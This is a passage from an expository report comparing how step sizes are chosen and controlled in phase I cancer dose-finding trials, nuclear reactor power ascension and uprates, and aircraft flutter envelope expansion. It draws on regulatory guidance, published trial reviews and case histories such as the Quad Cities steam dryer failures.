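After one good result, dose 5 has the estimated DLT rate closest to the 20% target, so the second patient would skip dose 4 and get a dose that the investigators had expected to harm half of those who took it. There is also a 57% chance that dose 5's true DLT rate is above the target.

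In their first simulations, O'Quigley and others found no significant increase in the risk to patients. Korn and others disagreed in 1994. Rubinstein and Simon report that in their simulations the method was substantially more likely than the standard design to treat patients above the MTD, sometimes by two or more dose levels. This happened because every patient received the current best estimate of the MTD, even at the start, when that estimate was little more than a guess.

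### Limits on what the model can do

Goodman and others proposed starting at the usual low dose and never skipping a level. In the example, the trial would then move from dose 3 to dose 4 instead of dose 5. They also went back to treating patients in groups, so that each update would use more evidence. According to the 2009 review by Le Tourneau and colleagues, many trials now also set a maximum increase that doctors may not exceed, even if the dose calculated from the model is higher.

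Overdose control restricts the method further by letting doctors raise the dose only if the probability that the new dose is above the MTD stays below a limit, often 25%. In the table, that rules out doses 3, 4 and 5, even though the estimated DLT rate for each is below 20%. Some trials add a second limit, such as a 5% chance of a gross overdose. These limits make the size of a step depend on how uncertain the estimate is and allow larger steps as evidence accumulates.

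Later updates change the estimates less. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau, 2015) describes a trial in which five patients tolerate doses 1 to 3 before the sixth has a DLT at dose 4. The model then estimates a 14% DLT rate at dose 3, the closest of any dose to the 20% target, so the seventh patient gets dose 3. When that patient tolerates it, the model recommends dose 4 for the eighth. This recommendation reasonably uses all seven results, but it gives the eighth patient a dose at which the only person treated so far had a DLT.

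None of this determines how far apart the dose levels should be. Rubinstein and Simon note that Goodman and others gave no guidance on spacing. Potter, who distrusted models built before anyone had taken the drug, proposed raising the dose by 50% at a time until the first DLT and only then fitting a model.

The cap on a dose increase can depend on earlier results. *A Phase I Study of PF-07062119, an Anti-GUCY2C/Anti-CD3 Bispecific Fc Antibody* describes a trial that allowed increases of up to 200%, or a step ratio of 3. After one DLT or two moderate side effects, the maximum fell to 100%. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (2024) describes a trial with no preset dose levels, in which the next increase is smaller after a moderate side effect than after a mild one.

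### Interval designs

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) can be used by hospitals that have no statistician to refit a model after every few patients, because a statistician calculates two cut-offs for the DLT rate before the trial starts. Doctors raise the dose if the observed rate at the current dose is at or below the lower cut-off, reduce it if the rate is above the upper one, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

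The cut-offs depend on the target rate *φ*, the highest rate that would suggest the dose is too weak (*φ*₁), and the lowest that would be too toxic (*φ*₂). *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives the formulas:

lower cut-off = ln[(1 − *φ*₁) / (1 − *φ*)] / ln[*φ*(1 − *φ*₁) / (*φ*₁(1 − *φ*))]

upper cut-off = ln[(1 − *φ*) / (1 − *φ*₂)] / ln[*φ*₂(1 − *φ*) / (*φ*(1 − *φ*₂))]

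With a target of 30% and outer rates of 18% and 42%, the cut-offs are 23.6% and 35.8%. Doctors raise the dose after no DLTs in three patients, keep it the same after one and reduce it after two, much as they would under the 3+3 rule. The two methods differ when two of six patients have DLTs. The 3+3 rule would stop escalation, but the 33% rate falls between the BOIN cut-offs, so a BOIN trial treats more patients at the same dose. Doctors use the results to decide whether to raise or lower the dose, but the size of each step comes from a list the investigators drew up in advance.

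### Measuring the drug in the blood

In 1986 Collins and others proposed basing the steps on exposure, the drug's concentration in the blood added up over time. They found that for many cancer drugs, exposure predicted toxicity better than dose did. Doctors would measure exposure in the first patients and compare it with a target, the exposure in mice at the LD10. In one version of the plan, they would divide the target exposure by the measured exposure and take the square root to get the first step ratio.

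The advantage is clearest for a drug like doxorubicin, whose MTD is 50 times the starting dose. People tolerate such a high dose because they clear the drug from the blood much faster than mice do. If exposure rises in proportion to dose, the first patients have about a fiftieth of the target exposure, and the first increase multiplies the dose by the square root of 50, or about 7. If the trial then follows the usual shrinking percentage increases, starting at 100%, it passes the MTD after six increases instead of 11.

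Rubinstein and Simon report that Collins and others expected the method to cut the number of patients by 20% to 50%. But laboratories must measure blood levels before each step, and data from mice can be misleading. In one trial, patients' bodies converted the drug into a toxic product that mice did not make, and this product reached ten times the concentration of the original drug. Le Tourneau and colleagues also warn in their 2009 review that if one patient has unusually low exposure, the next may get a highly toxic dose. The method gradually fell out of use.

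### How the methods compare in real trials

*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) compared 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecular pathways. The table gives averages for the three main methods.

| Method | Trials | MTD divided by starting dose | Patients treated below the MTD | Patients treated above the MTD |
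|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 41 | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| Accelerated titration | 35 | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| Modified continual reassessment | 6 | 30 | 23 | 4 |

The two newer methods covered a much wider range of doses without treating many more patients below the MTD. The reassessment trials also treated fewer than half as many patients above the MTD. But there were only six such trials, and investigators may have chosen faster methods for drugs that had looked safe over a wide range of doses in animal tests.

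Simulations avoid that problem, but their safety results are less favourable. Paoletti and colleagues report that the continual reassessment method has a slightly higher risk of overdosing than the 3+3 rule. It is better than the rule at finding the MTD, except when the MTD is one of the two lowest doses. All the methods usually find the MTD no more than 60% of the time.

Paoletti and colleagues blame the small number of patients and the crude measure of harm more than the rules for choosing doses. A European database of 54 trials contained 25,000 adverse events possibly related to treatment, but investigators used only the 161 dose-limiting toxicities to set the maximum tolerated dose. Using the milder events too might therefore improve the choice of dose more than another rule for changing it would.

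Surveys disagree about how far practice has changed. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found that about 74% of trials published from 2020 to 2022 used the 3+3 rule and about 10% used model-based designs. A study of 367 trials from 2021 to 2024, summarised in OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*, found that the share with Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as a review of industry-sponsored protocols. This may explain part of the gap, because protocols show how investigators plan new trials, while published results often come from trials planned years earlier.

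Trials still use small fixed steps where doctors already know the drug. *Liposomal irinotecan (HR070803) in combination with 5-fluorouracil and leucovorin* (2024) describes a 3+3 trial of a new form of an established chemotherapy drug. Its doses were 60, 80, 100 and 120 milligrams per square metre, so the step ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.2.

### What regulators ask for

Recent guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses more on choosing the final dose than on the steps towards it, unlike the European Medicines Agency's guideline on first trials in humans. In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus to stop developers from automatically taking the MTD into later trials. Many targeted drugs work fully at lower doses, and Li and colleagues found that about half of dose-escalation trials never reached an MTD.

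Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, describes two nonbinding FDA documents. The first, from August 2024, recommends randomly assigning patients to several doses to compare them, and monitoring how well patients tolerate the drug over longer periods. Toxicity in the first course can be a poor guide to longer-term tolerability. Paoletti and colleagues cite the lung cancer drug ceritinib, for which 62% of patients at the MTD needed a lower dose after the third course.

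The second document, a draft from January 2026, covers Bayesian methods in drug trials generally. Its section on cancer doses describes the continual reassessment method and BOIN as ways to find the MTD. The FDA has separately judged a standard version of BOIN fit for purpose. Mukherjee complains that the draft gives little detail on designs that weigh benefit against toxicity, although a trial that measures only toxicity cannot find the dose with the best balance of the two.

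## Reactor power: quarter steps in new plants, steps of a few percent in uprated ones

The crew of a new nuclear reactor starts with a maximum power that engineers have already calculated, whereas doctors in a phase I trial still have to find the maximum dose. The reactor's maximum is its rated power, the most heat that the licence allows the core to pass to the cooling water. The plant's safety analyses depend on this figure, and the crew raises power towards it mainly to find out whether those analyses are right.

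The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later raises the power limit of some plants, if the owner can show that the equipment can handle the increase. This is called a power uprate. The crew then takes the reactor past the highest level at which it has ever run, in steps of 1% to 4% of rated power instead of a quarter.

### From first fuel to full power

Two other stepwise processes come before the increases in power. In the first, workers load the fuel in increments while instruments count neutrons. The count rises as the core gets closer to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, and the crew compares the rise with a prediction. In its guide to initial test programs (Regulatory Guide 1.68), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends a loading order in which each added piece of fuel contributes less to the chain reaction than the earlier ones, so the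 steps get smaller as the core fills.

The crew then starts the chain reaction by withdrawing control rods or diluting the boron in the water, since the rods and boron absorb neutrons. At this stage the NRC limits how fast the neutron level grows instead of the step size. The level should take at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, or a little over a minute to grow tenfold. The first tests after that normally stay below 5% power.

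From there the crew goes up in plateaus, which are steady power levels at which it runs a set of tests. In a pressurized-water reactor, where high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, the NRC wants hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% as a minimum. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the core goes straight to the turbine, and the crew can change the power either with the control rods or by pumping more or less water through the core. The NRC therefore asks the owner to choose hold points that combine power with flow. (Flight testers also have to step in two variables.)

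Some tests recur at every plateau. Besides checking the power distribution and the heat balance, the crew measures how the chain reaction responds to a change in power and looks for resonance in the steam pipes. Other tests belong to particular levels:

| Approximate power | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | Cut off both the turbine generator and outside electricity |
| 25% | Time the closing of the main steam valves; check the relief valves |
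| 50% | Insert one powerful control rod fully and check the rest of the core |
| 75–85% | Control the swings in power that xenon, a fission product, can cause (pressurized-water reactors) |
| 100% | Trip the turbine; disconnect the generator from the grid at full load |

The most severe tests come last, after the crew has checked most of the equipment that must respond to them. The NRC asks for this order so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

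The people who approve each rise in power work for the owner and its contractors, not for the regulator. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), a procedure for the reactor design built at Vogtle in Georgia, describes the usual chain of review, which ends with a committee of the plant superintendent and the site managers of the reactor supplier and the architect-engineering firm. These people know the plant well but have a commercial interest in reaching full power. NRC inspectors pick at least four start-up tests per reactor, watch the crew carry them out and analyze the results themselves. The owner does not have to delay a test until an inspector arrives.

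### What the quarter steps are for

The NRC gives several reasons for raising power in stages. Tests at each level show whether the builders followed the design and whether the models behind the safety analyses are right, and they give the operators practice. They also reveal faults while the core still holds little radioactive material. But the agency does not want long delays, because they may be a sign of a poor design or a weak organisation. Owners have typically allowed at least three months for start-up testing, and the NRC expects them to justify a much shorter schedule.

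None of this explains why a stage should be a quarter of rated power. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeats the figure in the guide's appendices on power-ascension tests and on writing procedures, but does not derive it in either. The current text dates from 2013. NRC staff found no problem with its technical content in a February 2023 review, but the agency decided to revise the guide, mainly to merge it with related guides and catch up with newer international standards. It planned a draft for mid-2024.

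Equal steps of 25% have step ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.33, almost exactly those that Penel and Kramar found in the median cancer trial with a "modified Fibonacci" scheme. The resemblance is a coincidence, since any series that rises from zero in equal steps has these ratios. Still, a reactor crew raises power about as steeply as a cautious oncologist raises a dose, so step size does not explain why the reactor's climb is safer.

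Two other safeguards probably matter more. One is the high-flux trip, which shuts the reactor down automatically if the neutron level passes a set value. Before each rise, the crew resets the trip to no more than 20% above the next plateau. On the way from 50% to 75%, for example, the trip could be set as high as 90%. If harm began just above 50%, power could then reach 1.8 times the harmful level, rather than the 1.5 times implied by the planned step, but the trip would enforce that limit automatically within moments.

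At the 25% plateau, inspectors also confirm that the owner has compared its extrapolated results with the plant's predicted performance. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells them in Inspection Procedure 72600 to pay most attention to core limits, such as the heat produced per foot of fuel rod. The owner must already have put the operating rules for the next level into effect. Regulatory Guide 1.68 goes a little further by calling for some of these figures to be extrapolated to the next trip setting.

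An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the limit is 13 kilowatts per foot, and engineers predict 7.0 for the hottest stretch of fuel at 50% power. If heat output rises in proportion to power, that stretch will produce 10.5 at the 75% plateau and 12.6 at a trip setting of 90%, just inside the limit. Now suppose the crew measures 7.6 at 50%. The reactor is in no danger, and the figure would be only 11.4 at 75%, but at the trip setting it would be 13.7, which is over the limit. The crew can look for the cause before raising power, and can also lower the trip setting to 85%, where the extrapolated figure is 12.9.

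This comparison works only if the prediction is a best estimate. The NRC wants it based on real or expected values, not on the deliberately pessimistic ones engineers use to analyse accidents. A plant would nearly always do better than a pessimistic prediction, so a wrong model could go unnoticed.

Quarter steps are reasonable in a new plant largely because the crew can compare its measurements with the design, most of the relevant harm shows up quickly, and the operators can reduce power again. An uprated plant may lack the first two conditions.

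### Going past the old limit

Owners get more power from an existing reactor by loading more fresh fuel or fuel with a higher share of fissile uranium. The NRC's *Power Uprates*, a training manual, divides uprates into three kinds. The smallest, of less than 2%, come from measuring the power more precisely, which lets the owner run closer to the true limit. "Stretch" uprates of up to about 7% use spare capacity in the original design. Extended uprates go as high as 20% and usually require the owner to replace or modify large equipment such as turbines, pumps and transformers. The NRC had approved 139 uprates by April 2011.

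For an extended uprate, the NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006) require the owner to list every original start-up test done at 80% of the original power or above, along with any lower-power test whose result the uprate would invalidate. The owner must then repeat each test or justify leaving it out. Experience at similar plants can justify an omission, but the damage at Quad Cities, in Illinois, shows why reviewers should also check whether the higher power introduces a new physical effect.

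Quad Cities has two boiling-water reactors. At the top of each reactor vessel is a steam dryer, a large steel structure whose vanes remove droplets from the steam before it leaves for the turbine. A dryer has no safety function, but a piece that breaks off can travel down the steam line and jam something that does. The NRC manual lists what happened after extended uprates at Quad Cities and at Dresden, another Illinois plant:

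| Date | Reactor | Time at uprated power | Damage to the dryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Quad Cities 2 | 90 days | Cover plate broke; pieces reached the steam line |
| June 2003 | Quad Cities 2 | 300 days | Hood, internal braces and tie bars failed |
| October 2003 | Dresden 2 | 700 days | Four-inch cracks in the hood |
| November 2003 | Quad Cities 1 | 330 days | Hood failed; a plate measuring 6 by 9 inches was lost |
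| December 2003 | Dresden 3 | 300 days | Two four-inch cracks right through the hood |
| March 2004 | Quad Cities 2 | 240 days | Many new defects, some near reinforcements added in 2003 |

The manual attributes uprate problems mainly to insufficient analysis or understanding of the extra power's effects, or to carelessness over details. It also describes an easily missed effect. The extra steam flows faster, which can shake a part harder at the same frequency, but can also change the frequency and cause vibration where there was none. Steam rushing past the mouth of a closed side pipe, such as the stub leading to a safety valve, can make the pipe resonate like a bottle when someone blows across the top, sending pressure waves to the dryer.

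An engineer who has measured only the smooth growth of vibration at lower power will not foresee a resonance. A longer plateau would not necessarily have helped either, because the damage was metal fatigue, which builds up over a huge number of small movements. At Quad Cities, the pressure tone was 156 cycles a second, a rate at which a part vibrates about 1.2 billion times in 90 days. If the crew had stopped for a week at every level and then looked for cracks, it might well have found none.

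Section 1's formulas could not handle this problem of late harm, but reactor engineers have a good solution. Steel can vibrate more or less indefinitely without cracking if the stress stays below a certain level. Gauges can measure the stress within hours, so a crew that keeps it below that level does not have to wait months to see whether the steel cracks.

### The second attempt at Quad Cities

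In 2005 Exelon Generation, the plant's owner, installed a completely redesigned dryer in Quad Cities 2 and fitted it with accelerometers, strain gauges and pressure sensors. Exelon Generation's *Commitments and Plans Related to Extended Power Uprate Operation* (2005) set out a power increase with 41 test conditions. The crew was to hold for 24 hours at the old limit of 2,511 megawatts of heat (MWt), then raise power in six steps of about 63 MWt each, or 2.5% of the old limit, followed by two steps of about half that size.

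Exelon wanted to test its method of prediction as well as the dryer. At the lower power levels, analysts used gauges on the steam pipes to predict the loads on the dryer without seeing the readings from the dryer's own sensors. The company promised to write the criteria for judging these predictions before the assessment began, and to discuss with the NRC whether the prediction at the highest power should also be blind.

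The plan for reducing power was less strict in one respect, because it let the plant return to a level that had produced a bad result. A damaged dryer lets more water through, so the crew regularly sampled the steam for moisture. If a sample contained more than 0.1%, Exelon would return to the power level at which the crew had taken it and wait there for a second sample. This rule allowed for the delay in the laboratory, during which the crew might have raised the power. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, does not let a drug trial repeat a dose that has met a stopping rule. For clearer signs of damage, Exelon promised to reduce power to the old limit or lower.

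### Susquehanna: the limits come first

The two boiling-water reactors at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, went through the same kind of uprate a few years later, and their owner, PPL, knew about the problems at Quad Cities. PPL asked to raise each reactor's power by about 13%, from 3,489 to 3,952 MWt (Federal Register, 2007). Earlier, smaller uprates had taken both reactors to about 106% of their original power, and both dryers had a history of fatigue cracks. PPL's analysis showed that parts of the dryers would exceed their fatigue limits at the new power, so it decided to replace both dryers.

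PPL argued that Susquehanna was less exposed than Quad Cities. In the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Power Uprates Subcommittee* (2007), PPL's lead engineer for the uprate, John Bartos, says steam would reach 153 feet per second after the full uprate, compared with 168 at Quad Cities before any uprate. Vermont Yankee, another boiling-water reactor with a recent uprate, also had faster steam than Susquehanna. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, objected that velocity matters only in relation to the dimensions of the pipes, which determine where a resonance will fall. A slower plant could therefore, in principle, have a resonance where a faster one does not.

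PPL had better evidence from scale models. The NRC reports in its safety evaluation that resonance in the safety-valve pipes began at a flow speed of 0.18 times the speed of sound, well above the 0.1 expected after the uprate. NRC staff agreed that a strong resonance was unlikely, but thought a weak one might occur at or near full uprated power.

Predicting the actual stress in the dryer was harder. Engineers measured strain in the steam pipes, calculated the pressure waves inside them, and used an acoustic model to convert those waves into loads on the dryer and a structural model to convert the loads into stresses. John Sieber, a member of the committee, called the link between pipe and dryer "a sort of a stretch". The company that built the acoustic model had estimated that the model's loads were 24% on the safe side partway through the uprate. But 1985 measurements from an instrumented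 dryer in Susquehanna 1 showed that the model's loads were too low. When the NRC asked about the contradiction, PPL acknowledged a bias of 95% in the unsafe direction and applied a correction factor to the calculated stresses.

The NRC staff did not fully accept PPL's estimate of the error either. PPL had averaged it over a band of frequencies wide enough to hide the model's worst errors, which occurred near the 156 Hz tone at Quad Cities. The staff still considered the correction factor large enough. Because the model was so uncertain, PPL had to rely on measurements during the power increase for much of what design calculations establish in a new plant.

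PPL got some of those measurements early by having the crew slowly close the valve on one of the four steam lines at 85% of the reactor's original power. The other three lines then carried all the steam, and the flow in each rose to about 113% of its original full-power value. This let PPL see how the steam lines behaved at the higher flow before it raised the reactor to the matching power. The method has limits, since one line is always missing from the data, and PPL had to combine results from different runs and use the worst combination.

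The licence set conditions for the power increase. McKinney (2008), in *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station Unit 1 Operating License No. NPF-14 License Conditions*, lists what PPL had to specify in its procedures before Unit 1 could exceed its old limit of 3,489 MWt: the hold points and how long each would last, what the crew would inspect and measure, which results would be acceptable, and what the crew would do if a result was unacceptable. The plateaus above the old limit were 3,611 and 3,733 MWt.

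Rausch (2011), in *Extended Power Uprate Master Test Procedure*, gives the rules for Unit 2's final climb, from 3,733 to 3,855 and then 3,952 MWt. They work like this:

1. The crew raises power by about 3.5% of 3,489 MWt, which is 122 MWt, and stops. (The last step is only 97 MWt, because it reaches the new limit.)
2. It collects data, inspects the plant and evaluates how the dryer is performing.
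3. PPL sends the evaluation to the NRC and may not go higher until 96 hours after the agency's project manager confirms that it has arrived.
4. If a measurement exceeds its "Level 1" limit at any point, the crew goes back to a power at which it does not. PPL must then explain the discrepancy and document that the dryer is still sound before it tries again.

The Level 1 limit for Unit 2 is a curve that sets a maximum for each frequency of vibration. A small resonance would show up as a peak against this curve, but a single limit on total vibration could miss it because it would add little to the total. PPL also had to stop if it saw a resonance growing out of proportion, even before the peak reached the limit.

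PPL could change many details of the test programme without approval, but it needed the NRC's prior approval to make the steps larger or to loosen the Level 1 limits or the method for deriving them. The 96-hour wait is a weaker control because it gives the NRC time to object but does not require its approval. If the NRC has not objected by the end of the wait, the plant's management decides whether to proceed.

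### Deciding before seeing the data

Mike Crowthers presented PPL's test plan to the committee in October 2007. He said the crew would first hold at the old limit, and the plant's own safety review committee would then look at the data and decide whether to go on. Otto Maynard, a member of the committee hearing the plan, asked what the criteria were for that first decision. PPL had limits on the stress itself but had not yet decided how much margin it wanted before taking the first step.

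Maynard told the NRC hearing that PPL should set its criteria in advance, because "It's easy for a group to get around and convince themselves" once they are looking at data without any. Rick Pagodin of PPL agreed, and said the plant needed a figure for what the measurements should be at the old limit if the prediction for the next step was right. Checking the measurements against that figure is similar to the comparison that NRC inspectors look for at the 25% plateau of a new reactor, except that here the result also has to leave enough margin for a step to power levels beyond the plant's experience.

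The schedule was slow for a reactor. The crew would raise power at about 1% an hour, so each step would take about three and a half hours, but PPL expected Unit 1's climb to take about 40 days with the holds and reviews. Unit 1 would then run for a whole fuel cycle at 3,733 MWt, roughly halfway through the uprate. Its new dryer had instruments and Unit 2's did not, so PPL planned to use Unit 1's results to correct the predictions for Unit 2 before taking that reactor to full uprated power. The long pause also gave inspectors a chance to check Unit 1's dryer for cracks after months at the new power level.

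PPL did not plan to run every test at full power. With each unit at 3,733 MWt, it planned to trip one of the pumps that return water to the reactor, confirm that the rest of the water supply kept running, and project the result to full power. It also decided not to repeat two of the largest tests from the original start-up, one that cut off the turbine's electrical load and one that shut all the main steam valves at once. Both events had already happened at Susquehanna in normal operation, and PPL judged that repeating them would add too little information to justify the wear on the reactor.

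### Is there a reason for 3.5%?

The licence conditions set the 3.5% step without deriving it. PPL gave the advisory committee no derivation, and the NRC's evaluation of the dryer contains none. The figure may have been chosen for convenience, since two such steps make up Unit 1's planned first increase of 7%. But the physics of vibration allows a rough check.

PPL assumed that, without a resonance, the loads on the dryer would grow with the square of the steam speed. Steam speed rises almost in proportion to power, so a step ratio of *r* would multiply the load by about *r*². The table applies this to the climbs in this section.

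| Climb | Levels | Step ratio | Increase in load per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pressurized-water reactor | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 2.0, 1.5, 1.33 | 300%, 125%, 78% |
| Quad Cities 2 (2005 plan) | 2,511 to 2,945 MWt in eight steps | 1.025, falling to 1.01 | 5%, falling to 2% |
| Susquehanna 1 (2008) | 3,489, 3,611, 3,733 MWt | 1.035, 1.034 | 7%, 7% |
| Susquehanna 2 (2011) | 3,733, 3,855, 3,952 MWt | 1.033, 1.025 | 7%, 5% |

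If the crew has measured a stress *s* and the limit is *S*, the largest step that should stay within the limit is therefore:

*r* = √(*S* / *s*)

The engineering code's fatigue limit for the dryer was 13,600 pounds per square inch. If the crew measured 12,700, the formula would allow a step of only 3.5%. A measurement of 10,000 would allow 17%, more than the whole 13% uprate. By this reasoning, a plant with a comfortable margin could go from the old power limit to the new one in a single step.

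Small steps make sense because the square law may be wrong. A resonance can occur over a narrow range of steam speeds and add far more load than the law predicts, and measurements at lower power can't show how large it will be. Smaller steps also limit how much damage a fault can do before somebody examines the data, since the crew spends only a few hours between holds. But the 3.5% figure doesn't seem to be based on a calculation of how quickly a resonance might grow, and Exelon had chosen steps of 2.5% and 1% for a similar problem.

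The spacing of the measurements matters at least as much as the spacing of the holds. PPL had to collect data every hour as power rose, which at 1% an hour gave it three or four readings within each 3.5% step. The crew could therefore detect a sharp resonance and turn back before reaching the next hold. For a danger that instruments can detect that quickly, the crew had a chance to stop about every 1%, even though formal reviews came only every 3.5%.

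## Flight testing: small steps in speed and dynamic pressure

Test crews clear a new aircraft for higher speeds in steps, a process they call envelope expansion. The envelope is the range of speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft may fly. A reactor crew can usually reduce power before a bad reading turns into damage, but flutter can destroy an aircraft in seconds. Flight testers therefore need warning before flutter begins, and the right step size depends largely on how early that warning comes.

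In the early years of aviation, Kehoe writes, pilots flew to top speed to see whether the structure stayed stable. In 1935 Von Schlippe, in Germany, began shaking aircraft in flight at gradually higher airspeeds and plotting how strongly they responded. The method worked until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during a test, probably because the shaking and recording equipment was inadequate. A 1941 American test of a Cessna AT-8 stopped just short of destructive flutter.

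### Damping, dynamic pressure and Mach number

Flutter often involves two vibrations of the same structure, such as a wing that bends up and down while also twisting. At low speed, both vibrations lose energy and die away. As speed rises, the air loads change the frequencies of the two vibrations, often bringing them closer together. At a high enough speed, the bending and twisting combine and draw energy from the airflow, which makes each swing larger than the last.

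Engineers often express damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, as a coefficient *g*. At a *g* of 0.03, each swing is about 9% smaller than the one before. At zero the vibration continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows.

Dynamic pressure is half the air density times the square of the airspeed, and it sets the size of the air loads. Flight testers usually give speeds as equivalent airspeed, the speed that would produce the same dynamic pressure in sea-level air. (All speeds in knots below are equivalent airspeeds.) Because dynamic pressure rises with the square of this speed, equal steps in knots are unequal steps in air load:

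| Step in equivalent airspeed | Added dynamic pressure (pounds per square foot) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 350 knots | 110 | 36% |
| 350 to 400 knots | 127 | 31% |
| 400 to 450 knots | 144 | 27% |
| 450 to 500 knots | 161 | 23% |

The last step in this schedule adds nearly 50% more dynamic pressure than the first, although the shrinking percentages make the schedule look more cautious as it goes on. To add the same amount of dynamic pressure each time, a crew going from 300 to 500 knots in four steps would need steps of about 61, 52, 46 and 42 knots.

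The Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. It matters separately because the shock waves that form as the airflow reaches the speed of sound can change the air loads even if dynamic pressure stays the same. According to Kehoe, speeds around Mach 1 are still the most critical for flutter.

Crews vary dynamic pressure separately from Mach number by choosing the altitude. At a fixed Mach number, dynamic pressure is proportional to outside air pressure. An aircraft flying at Mach 0.8 therefore meets about 50% more dynamic pressure at 10,000 feet than at 20,000 feet.

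Norton's *Structures Flight Test Handbook* (1990), a training aid for US Air Force engineers, explains that aircraft can generally reach high Mach numbers only at high altitude, and high dynamic pressures only at low altitude. Dynamic pressure is usually the more dangerous of the two, so crews may fly the high-Mach tests first, in thin air. Raising one quantity at a time also helps engineers tell which one caused a change in damping.

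### What happens at one test point

A crew goes through much the same sequence at every speed:

1. The pilot holds a steady speed and altitude. Norton wants airspeed readings that are reliable to within 2 or 3 knots, since an unnoticed error could make a step larger than planned.
2. The crew shakes the structure, for example by striking the control stick, oscillating a control surface or running a shaker through a range of frequencies.
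3. Engineers, usually on the ground, calculate the frequency and damping of each vibration from the sensor signals.
4. They compare the results with predictions from calculations and ground tests, much as reactor crews do at each plateau.
5. They extend the trend in damping to the next planned speed, and to the speed at which damping would reach zero.
6. If the results are acceptable, the test director clears the pilot to accelerate to the next point.

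If the aircraft is shaken too weakly, the rest of the sequence is of little use. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which engineers shook a tail fin in two ways. Rudder kicks revealed no problem at one speed, but small rockets set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower.

Kehoe reports that weak shaking also scatters the damping estimates and tends to make them too low, which is the safer error. But Norton warns that running the shaker through the frequencies too quickly makes the estimates slightly too high.

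### How large the steps are

Norton says the step size should depend on how close the aircraft is to its predicted flutter speed and how much the engineers trust the prediction, and gives no standard step in knots. Steps should shrink near that speed, or wherever damping drops rapidly, and the test conductor must be ready to take smaller steps than the plan lists. The first test point is an exception because the aircraft has to take off and climb before stepwise testing can begin, so Norton wants engineers to choose a conservative speed for it.

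Crews usually stop before damping falls below 0.02, although a military specification that Norton cites sets the minimum at 0.03. Engineers then estimate the speed at which damping would reach zero and set the aircraft's speed limit 15% below it.

US rules for large passenger aircraft use a similar margin. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to show that an aircraft would be free of flutter at speeds up to 15% above its design dive speed, which means 32% more dynamic pressure. Manufacturers have to rely on calculations for most of that margin, because the required flight tests stop at the maximum dive speed. The rule (14 CFR 25.629, as reproduced by CustomsMobile) also requires those tests to show that damping does not fall sharply as the aircraft approaches that speed.

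The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), a nonbinding circular on meeting the rule, does not set a speed increment either. It advises testers to look for a clear trend in damping as speed increases and, if they cannot find one, to fly enough points to be confident that damping is not getting worse. It attributes the 20% margin regulators used in the 1940s to Army research but does not explain why the margin is now 15%.

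For a NASA experiment, engineers built an 18-inch-long wing designed to flutter and mounted it on an F-15 fighter. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) describes 21 test points about 0.05 Mach apart, at altitudes of 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 feet. At 10,000 feet, each step added about 27 knots. The step from Mach 0.50 to 0.55 raised dynamic pressure by 21%, and the step from 0.75 to 0.80 raised it by 14%. Flutter destroyed the wing at 10,000 feet and Mach 0.83, or about 460 knots.

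At each point the crew recorded the aircraft's response to turbulence for 30 seconds and to a built-in shaker for 60 seconds. A full-sized aircraft needs far more tests, because it has many parts that can vibrate. Kehoe counts 489 shaker runs for the F-14 fighter and 177 for the Gulfstream III business jet.

Recent flights of NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed for quiet supersonic flight, show how a crew can use altitude. By 4 June 2026 the aircraft had made 15 test flights and reached Mach 0.95 at 43,000 feet, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). The next day it broke the sound barrier and reached about Mach 1.1, according to Wall's *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time* (2026). Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that it flew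 at Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later.

These figures are the milestones the press reported, and the steps between individual test points were probably smaller. Still, they show how climbing limits the rise in dynamic pressure as an aircraft accelerates. From Mach 0.95 at 43,000 feet to Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the Mach number rose by 47% but dynamic pressure rose by only about 22%. At 43,000 feet, the same increase in Mach number would have more than doubled the dynamic pressure.

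### Extrapolating the damping

Engineers most often justify the next step by plotting damping against speed and extending the curve. Kehoe reports that in a test of a KC-135 tanker with upturned wingtips, two vibrations at about 2.6 and 3.0 Hz combined and their damping fell gradually, so the team could stop in time.

An F-16 test allowed a direct check of the method. With a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, the aircraft oscillated by only a limited amount, so the pilot could safely increase speed until damping reached zero. A straight line through the earlier damping measurements closely predicted the speed at which this happened.

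Damping declined gradually in both cases. NASA's test wing gave less warning, because its damping showed no trend towards flutter until about 350 knots, 110 knots below its flutter speed. That left room for about four steps of the size flown at 10,000 feet, but would have left room for only two steps of 50 knots. Under the 15% rule, an aircraft that flutters at 460 knots could have a design dive speed of no more than 400 knots, so its crew would see less than half of the decline in damping.

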